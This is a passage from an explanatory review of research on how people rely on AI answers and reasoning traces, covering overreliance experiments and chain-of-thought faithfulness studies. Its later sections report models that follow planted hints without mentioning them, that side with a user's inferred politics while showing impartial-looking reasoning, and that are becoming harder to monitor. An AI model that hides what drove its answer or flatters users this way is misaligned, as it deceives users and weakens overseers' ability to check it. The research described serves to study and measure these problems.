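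Cabitza and Natali (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, using logic puzzles. The explanations influenced participants even though the advice was accurate, which Cabitza and Natali call an "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI). This may mean that people who see that an answer is right trust its explanation more than they should. If so, the answer can affect how people judge the reasoning, and asking only which of the two they rely on would miss this.

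### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Danry and colleagues found that a label with a reason moves people further than a label alone, but the label had a larger effect than the reason. Their finding is often misread as showing that reasons outweigh verdicts. The verdict also had the larger effect among the people who rated health statements. Reasoning still mattered in the experiment on moral scenes, where a flaw in it lowered agreement with a right verdict by about a point. All three sets of results are compatible with the verdict having the larger effect and reasons adding to it when they seem sound.

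The remaining differences depend partly on whether people had a view of their own. Most people can judge a moral scene or a song, and they tended to judge the AI by whether it agreed with them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) similarly found that people often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. People judging an unfamiliar headline may have little to go on except the label and the reason. But this doesn't fully explain the differences, because reasons added nothing significant for trivia, where people should also have had few firm opinions.

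The effect of a flaw also depends on what readers need to catch it. They can spot a contradiction between a "yes" and the figures below it from the text alone, and such contradictions reduced agreement. They have to look at the picture to spot an invented detail in its description. They need outside knowledge to spot a false premise in a logically valid argument, and false reasons of this kind increased belief in false headlines the most. The same people will tend to look critical in an experiment that uses contradictions and gullible in one that uses false but coherent arguments.

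The questions participants were asked could also push the results in either direction. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained an error before they asked about agreement, which would prompt almost anyone to look for one. Participants in the headline experiment only had to say whether the headline was true, which they could do without examining the reason. Detection rates in ordinary use are probably lower than the 69% for contradictions in moral arguments, because chatbot users are rarely asked to look for mistakes.

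## Why some people and tasks favour the reasoning

Looking for flaws in an AI system's reasoning takes effort, and people may sensibly decide it isn't worth it. Checking helps only if the reasoning contains something they can judge. Whether people make the effort and whether they can judge the reasoning both depend on the task and the person.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely by choice, and not because their minds leave them no alternative. They can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, either by solving it themselves or by using the explanation to check the answer. In its simplest form, the trade-off is:

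a check pays if verification cost < chance that the answer is wrong × loss avoided by catching the error

Each maze in their experiments had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents. One answer in five is wrong, so a check is worth at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking.

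Suppose that tracing a path drawn on the maze takes 9 seconds (3 cents), and that solving a large maze from scratch takes two minutes (40 cents). People should then check the answer only if they are given the path. If a small maze takes only 9 seconds to solve, the path makes no difference, because people should check the answer either way. And if a correct answer earns just 1 cent, a check is worth only 0.2 cents, or about half a second, so people should accept the answer without checking.

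This version overstates the value of checking, because finding that one exit is wrong doesn't reveal which of the other three is right. Someone who then guesses has a one in three chance of being right, which lowers the value of the check to about 3.3 cents, barely more than it costs. A more accurate AI also lowers the value. If the AI erred only 1% of the time, even the overstated value would justify only a second and a half of checking.

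Accepting an unchecked answer can therefore be sensible even when the answer turns out to be wrong, although the usual definition of overreliance includes this. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to that definition for this reason, and prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should defer to the AI, even if it turns out to be wrong that time.

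### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people and used some participants' data in more than one study. The explanation was the AI's path through the maze from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | People in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether a highlighted path came with the answer | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not clearly in medium or small ones |
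| Highlighted path, or the same path in words ("left, left, up") | 340 | People overrelied less with the highlighted path |
| How plainly the path exposed an error, in large mazes | 286 | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Reward of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, in large mazes | 114 | The larger reward reduced overreliance |
| How much pay people would give up to have the path | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than a written one |

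The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people who saw the written path overrelied on the AI about as much as people who saw only the answer. They had to match each word to a step in the maze, so the written path probably saved them little work. This is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters as well as its content.

The results for the smaller mazes are less informative. People overrelied much less in small mazes to begin with, so a path could not reduce overreliance by much. For medium mazes, the estimated effect was in the same direction as for large ones, but its 95% interval ran from −0.31 to 2.08 on the scale of the researchers' model, compared with 0.89 to 2.76 for large mazes. These intervals overlap considerably, so the path may have helped in medium mazes too.

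The finding of zero overreliance with the blue path comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers. It also depended on the researchers knowing where the AI had gone wrong. A system with that knowledge could correct its answer instead of marking the mistake in colour. The result mainly confirms that people reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong.

The reward experiment tests the benefit side of the theory most directly. In the first three studies, participants received the same $4 however they answered, so they had no financial reason to check anything. They may have wanted to be right, and some said they enjoyed the mazes. The theory can count both as benefits, but it becomes hard to refute if any unexplained effort can be attributed to an unmeasured benefit. In the last study, people's preference for the highlighted path over the written one was worth less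 than two cents, and it doesn't show whether they used the path to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the path's effect to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but they found no clear sign of this in large mazes. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy such thinking more tended to learn more. Enjoyment may make checking feel like less effort, but in the law-school problems these people also tended to overestimate their results.

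The biggest limitation of all five studies is that a correct answer always came with a valid path and a wrong answer always came with an impossible one. Participants could learn this pattern because they had practised with immediate feedback. A reasoning trace, by contrast, may contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, or reach a wrong answer without any step that looks wrong.

### When the reasoning cannot settle the question

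Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The three lines of Euclid's algorithm are useful in a similar way, because a reader can check the divisions without knowing how the model arrived at 21. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

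Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, sorted by whether the explanation made verification possible. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after they had been reported, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they put the short arguments for LSAT answers among the explanations that don't allow verification, although a reader with the passage could check many of them with enough work.

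Highlighted text is enough to check some AI answers but not others. If the AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader needs no further evidence. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a passage about stunning special effects. The passage is real and sounds positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader must read the whole review to discover this, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. An argument can also be sound on the facts it uses but omit the one that matters, as happened when managers in the hiring experiment had a rating that the AI lacked.

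Even a maze path can only prove that a way out exists. If the path goes through a wall, there may still be another way out. Recommendations are harder to check, because they usually claim that one option is better than the others. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that must name which of three exits has the shortest route. Showing the route to that exit is not enough to check the answer, so they suggest showing the shortest route to each exit. But the reader would still have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit.

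*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the maze results. In its experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The highlights reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. This effect disappeared as decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance.

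The explanation is that "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes longer than a small one, but it has a single clear solution that anyone can recognise. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. For each biography, they took the share of people who chose the most popular answer:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

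Difficulty runs from 0, when everyone agrees on a biography's profession, to 1, when each of the five professions gets about 20% of the answers, as it would from random guessing. If 60% agree, the difficulty is 0.5. Hard biographies took no longer to read than easy ones, but they fitted more than one profession. Highlighting the word "patients" would not help someone who can't decide between physician and surgeon. But someone who already knows the answer can see when the AI has relied on the wrong words.

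The evidence for this pattern comes from 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Many had middling difficulty scores and none scored above 0.66, so the possible harm at the hard end is especially uncertain. The researchers had also expected the highlights to make no difference to easy decisions. Still, the two experiments are compatible if an explanation helps when it leads to an answer the reader can recognise as right or wrong. That answer may be hard to find, as in the large mazes, or easy, as with the easy biographies.

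### Advice with and without reasons

Psychologists have found that people tend to give too little weight to advice from other people. On average, they move 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), which combined 346 results. At that rate, someone who guesses that an orange has 40 calories and then hears an estimate of 140 would settle on 79. If both people are equally likely to be right, the midpoint, 90, would usually be more accurate.

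Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute this discounting to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons, so their own opinion seems better supported. If this is correct, showing an AI's reasoning should make people give its answer more weight, as many of the experiments with explanations found.

Later research suggests that not knowing the reasons behind advice explains at most part of why people favour their own opinions. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which researchers secretly swapped some people's opinions with the advice they received. People still favoured the opinion they believed was theirs, although they had formed the other one and should have had better access to the reasons for it. They may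 have made up reasons for the swapped opinion on the spot, or simply preferred whichever opinion was labelled as theirs.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that people kept discounting advice even when they received feedback after every trial and information about how good the adviser was. This result doesn't rule out Yaniv and Kleinberger's account, because people can know that an adviser is good without knowing the reasons for a particular piece of advice. Discounting may also come from anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust it too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) lists both as possible causes and notes that they can operate together.

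All of this research starts with people who have already formed an opinion, so it should apply best to cases like a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then consults an AI. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and therefore have no opinion of their own to give too much weight. Getting people to discount advice less helps only when the advice is good.

### When good arguments beat confident ones

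Reasons are more valuable when people can tell good ones from bad ones. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, found that people can do this very well with certain logical problems. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, although most people say there isn't enough information. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her.

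In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and then read another participant's argument for the right one. Of these, 65 (39%) changed their minds. None of the 19 people who had solved the problem changed theirs after reading an argument for the wrong answer. Higher initial confidence did not make people less likely to switch to the right answer, since 42% of the more confident half of those who were wrong did so, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

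The researchers then altered the problem so that the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. This argument persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly. The argument's wording, or just seeing a rival answer, is therefore unlikely to explain why so many people switched in the original version.

Discussion worked even better. Working alone, 22% of students solved the problem. After talking in small groups, 63% had the right answer. The analysis included 11 groups in which someone had already solved the problem. All 11 adopted that person's answer, even though the most confident member was wrong in four of them. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new problems alone. One of these had a different answer, so these students had learned more than the answer "yes".

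These experiments don't fully separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer, because no group saw the right answer without an argument. In another of the problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who sees the correct answer, 5 cents, can confirm it by adding 5 cents and $1.05, so they may not need the argument.

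Trouche, Sander and Mercier chose problems on which arguments were most likely to persuade people, so their results show what people can do rather than what they usually do. The problems needed no specialist knowledge, and the arguments took a sentence or two. Fok and Weld connect this research to AI through the idea of demonstrability, which requires, among other things, that people who can't solve a problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. The graduates who judged engineering-exam problems often didn't know enough. A model can also produce a more polished case for a wrong answer than most people would, and readers can't tell whether that case is sincere. Group members can question each other until the argument makes sense. Chatbot users can ask questions too, but the replies come from the same model that may have made the mistake.

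### Learning from results

People who can't verify an individual answer may still learn which kinds of answers to trust if they later find out whether the answers were right. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain, so a few results could greatly change how much people trust the answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of such learning in 74 earlier studies. They measured synergy, or how much better people did with AI than either the people or the AI did alone:

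synergy = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

Negative synergy means that the better of the two, the person or the AI, would have done better alone. In conditions with explanations but no feedback, synergy averaged −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it averaged 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. The estimated difference between these conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

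Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when an explanation is reliable, but the comparison can't establish this. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them assigned some participants to receive it and others not to. Only 24 of the 370 results combined feedback with explanations, and those studies may have used easier tasks or better explanations. Only three of the studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

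Positive synergy doesn't mean the explanation helped. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, where people received feedback, synergy was positive with or without explanations.

Ordinary users often get much worse feedback than participants in these studies. Someone whose code fails to run learns of the mistake at once, but someone who asks whether to refinance a mortgage may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice was good. Berger and colleagues caution that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

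### Scrutiny in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied how often people question a chatbot when nobody has set them a task. They used publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and a second set that ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute. In 368,644 cases, a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. Users visibly scrutinised the answer in 28.7% of these cases, either by checking it, such as by asking for a source, or by challenging it, such as by saying it was wrong.

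The answers contained little that users could easily check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A review of a small sample suggested that a third of the matches for such appeals were false positives. Excluding these, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

With topic, length and model held constant, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about twice as high after a partial refusal as after other answers, and about 1.7 times as high after a disclaimer. Expressions of uncertainty had a much weaker association with this ratio. Users also checked and challenged answers with links more often, perhaps because users who care about sources are more likely to get answers that include them. None of these associations shows that the feature itself prompted users to check or challenge the answer.

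The results for visible reasoning are mixed. Overall, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.28 times as high when the record included reasoning text as when it did not. It was 1.50 times as high in the publicly shared conversations but 0.86 times as high in the other collection. Users may have found more to dispute when they saw reasoning, or models may have produced it for questions that were already more contentious. The two collections contain different models and kinds of users, so the reversal is hard to interpret.

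The task predicted users' scrutiny better than the wording of the answer did, but neither predicted it well. A model given the topic, the user's aim and the stage of the conversation scored 0.592 at predicting users' reactions, where 0.5 is chance, while one given only the features of the answer scored 0.551. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Technical help was overrepresented in these conversations and writing was underrepresented, which fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy. A programmer can run the suggested code, but there is often no correct version of a sentence to compare a suggestion with.

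These conversation records miss people who left without replying and don't include clicks on sources. Biswas and Lin did not judge whether the answers were correct, so users may have been wrong to challenge an answer or right to accept one. A language model assigned the labels, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many cases it missed. The most serious gap for comparing reliance on reasoning with reliance on answers is that the records don't show whether users read the reasoning.

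## Whether the reasoning deserves the reliance it gets

Some people read a model's reasoning to find out whether the answer is right, so they treat the reasoning as an argument and check whether its steps support the answer. Others want to know how the model reached the answer, for instance whether a hiring recommendation depended on the applicant's name. They treat the reasoning as a report on the model, and that report can be false even if every step is correct.

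### Sound arguments and faithful reports

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give an example of a sound argument that is not a faithful report. Researchers traced the internal activity of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. Besides ordinary addition, the model used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits. That method does prove the answer: 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. But the description left out the lookup table. (Strictly, it was a post-hoc explanation, since the model wrote it after answering.)

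A right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm can illustrate the opposite case. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model writes that it will use the total given in the question. If it did use that total, the report is faithful, but the argument is bad and the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues use the same hint to illustrate a worse case, in which the model copies 32 into its working and doesn't mention the hint.

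Someone who needs only this perimeter can check the sum and ignore how the model found it. The model's method matters more to someone deciding whether to use the model for the next thousand triangles, because a model that copies totals from the question will give a wrong answer whenever the question states a wrong total.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't usually compare a trace with the model's true reasons, because they don't know the true reasons. The hint test gets around this by supplying one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure:

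1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C. Nothing else in the question changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

mention rate = switches to the hinted answer with a mention of the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

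The third step matters because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to report.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A later review, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), gives a rate well under 20%. That is too low to be an average of those two figures, but it may describe some kinds of hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues concluded that reading traces can reveal unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

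A newer and larger study, Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), is harder to interpret. It ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. Mehta divided by all the trials, not just those in which the hint changed the answer, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, although it looks close to them. For example, one question asked what GDP stands for and tagged a wrong option as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly and didn't mention the tag, which lowered the mention rate even though there was no influence to disclose.

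Mehta also found that models chose the hinted option in 1,281 of the main experiment's 5,788 trials, and 382 of those responses didn't mention the hint. But models chose one of the two other wrong options 1,075 times, an average of about 540 each. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for several hundred choices of the hinted option, including many of the 382. Mehta used another 220 trials, which had no hints, to count false reports of hints and not ordinary mistakes, so the published figures can't separate mistakes from hidden influence.

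When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta calls this evidence of "deliberate omission". But a model can reread the question before it replies, so a yes doesn't show that the hint affected the original answer.

Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the mention rate to 100%, but models also appeared to report hints in 68% of the trials that had none. Both figures are doubtful because Mehta's software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "metadata" as a report of a hint, so it would probably have counted "I see no hints".

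Mention rates also depend on whether the researcher reads the trace or the reply. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a test of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues, in which the traces acknowledged the planted influence 87.5% of the time and the replies only 28.6%. If this holds more widely, people whose chatbot hides the trace see only the less faithful text.

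### Newer models and subtler hints

Chatbots rarely see a professor's opinion at the top of an exam question. They more often pick up hints about what a user would like to hear, sometimes from the user's own files. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested the influence of such hints on 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model either received a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from material such as emails or browsing history. This information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email search.

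Gema and colleagues measured how many of the answers that took the user's side had reasoning traces recording a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, this share was lower when the information came through a tool than when it came in the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. An assistant that has read someone's mail may therefore side with that person while displaying reasoning that looks impartial.

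This standard is stricter than the hint test's, since a trace could mention the user's politics and still fail. The rates also depend on which language model judged the traces. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but the same main pattern. Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring between information from messages and information from tools for seven models, and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported tailoring increased when the information came in the message.

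For the leading commercial models of late 2026, outsiders have to rely mostly on what the developers disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews these disclosures up to mid-October. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning traces can detect what the model is doing, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said the model could do many more tasks without any trace. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its traces were still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

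Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures, including a set of faithfulness tests. They found that none of the three companies publishes all five, and that outsiders can't reproduce the published scores without access to the traces. So there is no good public estimate of how faithful these traces are, and the older figures of 25% and 39% shouldn't be used as one.

### Guessing which steps mattered

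Even a faithful trace would mislead readers who misunderstood how its steps depend on each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace influenced a later one.

The researchers first measured directly how earlier sentences influenced a later one. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 school mathematics problems, which gave 30 traces. The researchers split each trace into sentences and picked one as the target. They deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else before the target in place, and had the model write the target again. They then restored the deleted sentence and repeated the procedure with another. They set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so random variation in wording could not affect the result.

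A language model rated from 0 to 10 how similar the new sentence was to the original. A score of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more meant it had not. The researchers dropped the cases in between. They checked 200 judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw the problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, and had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the correct sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

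In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restated the problem, including the sprint length, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

People chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. That is 14.5 right answers out of 50 instead of 12.5. The difference is too consistent across 80 people to be luck on these particular questions, but it is very small. Individual scores ran from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. Agreement was not much of a guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose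 the same option, and that option was correct in only 40% of cases. (The abstract gives 42%.)

The average combines scores that differed widely between the models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's traces, clearly better than guessing, but 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal, but these figures suggest that some models' traces are easier to follow than others'.

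The readers' mistakes also look more reasonable given what deletion measures. Deleting the sentence with the sprint length changed little, probably because the length was still in the problem. A person who says that "each sprint is 60 meters" comes from that sentence has understood the argument but failed to predict how a particular model's wording would change. The experiment shows that people are poor at reading a trace as a report, even on problems they could solve themselves. It doesn't show that they misjudged whether an answer was right, because the models solved every problem in the test.

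More skilled readers might not do much better, because some of the information may not be in the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. They had the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared the results. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change the chance. The second, which looked much the same, led it to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

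Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The best did better than chance but fell far short of what was possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did reasonably well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one. Important steps were also less common in easy problems than in hard ones, so they may have been especially hard to find in the school problems in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

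### The case against treating a trace as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought does not by itself explain the model's computation. An explanation, in their terms, is an account of why and how the model produced its output. It is faithful only if it names every important cause and correctly describes how these led to the answer, though it need not include every internal calculation. They set four conditions for faithfulness:

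- Each step matters, so that reversing it would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated steps and not on some other cause.
- The account leaves out no important cause.
- The steps are sound.

The last condition can conflict with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful report would then have to include the mistake.

Their evidence is that traces often fail the other three. A model may follow a hint but write an unrelated justification, which hides the real cause of its answer. It may also make a mistake and correct it without saying so, as when it calculates the triangle's third side as 16 cm but later adds 13 cm. Or it may use a shortcut that it doesn't mention, as with 36 + 59.

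Barez and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer partly because of how these models are built. A language model performs many calculations in parallel, while a text can present only one line of thought at a time. The model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. When researchers deleted the step 144 = 12 × 12 from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, it still answered 12. Barez and colleagues note that much of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from smaller models.

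Barez and colleagues draw a more modest practical conclusion than their title suggests. They want researchers to stop treating a trace as sufficient evidence of how a model works and to test it first. Even occasional failures support that advice, since readers can't tell from the text alone which traces are unfaithful. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought made claims that depended on the traces being faithful. The evidence doesn't establish how often traces mislead when nobody has planted a hint.

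### What partly faithful reasoning is good for

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts an incomplete report as a false one. They agree that models often leave out the hint. In their own tests on three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. But they argue that any short text must leave something out, and that the reasoning may still have helped produce the answer.

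To test this, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written while the hint was there. If C is the hinted answer:

influence through the reasoning = P(C, given the reasoning written with the hint) − P(C, given the reasoning written without it)

Both probabilities are for the question without the hint, so any difference must come from the reasoning. With the professor's hint, the difference was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

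The researchers also generated many traces for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference. The language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint missed about two-thirds of the mentions that people found.

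This is a good objection to calling such traces meaningless, but it does little to help users. If the hint is missing from the one trace a user reads, it doesn't help that it would have appeared in another. And if a hint can influence the reasoning without appearing in it, it can slant the argument that the user reads. Someone who reads a persuasive case for C cannot tell that the model would have argued for A if the prompt had not included the professor's supposed opinion.

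A stronger reply is that reasoning can be useful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues present this view in the 2025 version of their paper. In their example, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can check it against the patient. Barez and colleagues answer that such explanations may lead people to trust the model too much and may hide systematic biases.

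Which side is right depends on how far the checkable facts settle the question. If the signs the doctor confirms are enough to establish the diagnosis, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. But if those signs fit two diseases, the model's choice between them may rest on something the explanation leaves out.

Jeripity Venkata found a similar problem with simpler facts. He showed models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, and found 71 cases in which a model accepted the document's claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The reasoning in these pairs was nearly as similar (0.78, where 1 means identical) as in pairs with the same answer (0.82). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated in both responses that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer, had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but accepted the document's claim that he was a politician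 in only one. The facts were relevant, but checking them would not have told a reader which answer to believe.

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful either. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed arguments in the reasoning traces of 12 open models. They counted an output as unfaithful if the planted argument had no effect, or if the model's position changed between the reasoning and the answer without explanation. By this test, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, though this isn't a rate for ordinary use because the researchers had tampered with the traces. Once they accounted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy had almost no relation to faithfulness.

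Barez and colleagues' argument removes one common justification for trusting the reasoning over the answer, which is that the reasoning shows where the answer came from. Without tests of the model, readers can't infer from its reasoning that nothing hidden influenced the answer, or that the model will handle the next case the same way. They can still rely on whatever they have checked, if that is enough to settle the question. But checking is difficult, and readers often miss flaws even when an experimenter has asked them to look.

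In the triangle example, the model's reasoning gives the third side as 16 cm, which would make the perimeter 33 cm. Its final answer is 30 cm, with no mention of the correction. A reader who trusts the reasoning over the answer will wrongly choose 33 cm, while one who checks the reasoning will find that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm and can accept 30 cm based on their own calculation.

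## What reasoning to show, and in what form

Readers can catch a mistake in reasoning only if the text they see contains it or helps them find it. That depends on how much of the reasoning a designer shows and how the designer arranges it.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The tiles are 6 inches across, and the question asks for the area in square feet. The room measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Suppose a model answers 100 because it multiplied the 200 tiles by half a foot, the length of a tile, instead of by a tile's area. The table shows four invented texts that could accompany this wrong answer.

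| Form | Text beside the answer "100 square feet" | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. Each is 6 inches, or 0.5 feet. 200 × 0.5 = 100. Let me double-check: half of 200 is 100. | Every step, including the faulty one |
| Summary | I counted the tiles, converted their size to feet and multiplied to get the area. | Only the general method |
| Contrastive explanation | Many people would answer 200, which is the number of tiles. But each tile is only half a foot across, so the area is 100. | Whether 200 is wrong (it is) and whether half a foot is the right number to multiply by |
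| Two-sided explanation | For: there are 200 tiles, and 6 inches is half a foot. Against: half a foot is a length, and four of these tiles fit in one square foot. | Whether the objection is right, by drawing a square foot |

The mistake is hardest to find in the summary, which leaves out the numbers and the calculation, so the reader has to solve the problem to find it. The trace contains the mistake, but its arithmetic is correct and the double-check only repeats that arithmetic, so the reader has to notice that 0.5 feet is the wrong quantity. A real trace could also be many times longer than this one.

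### Plans, subquestions and plain steps

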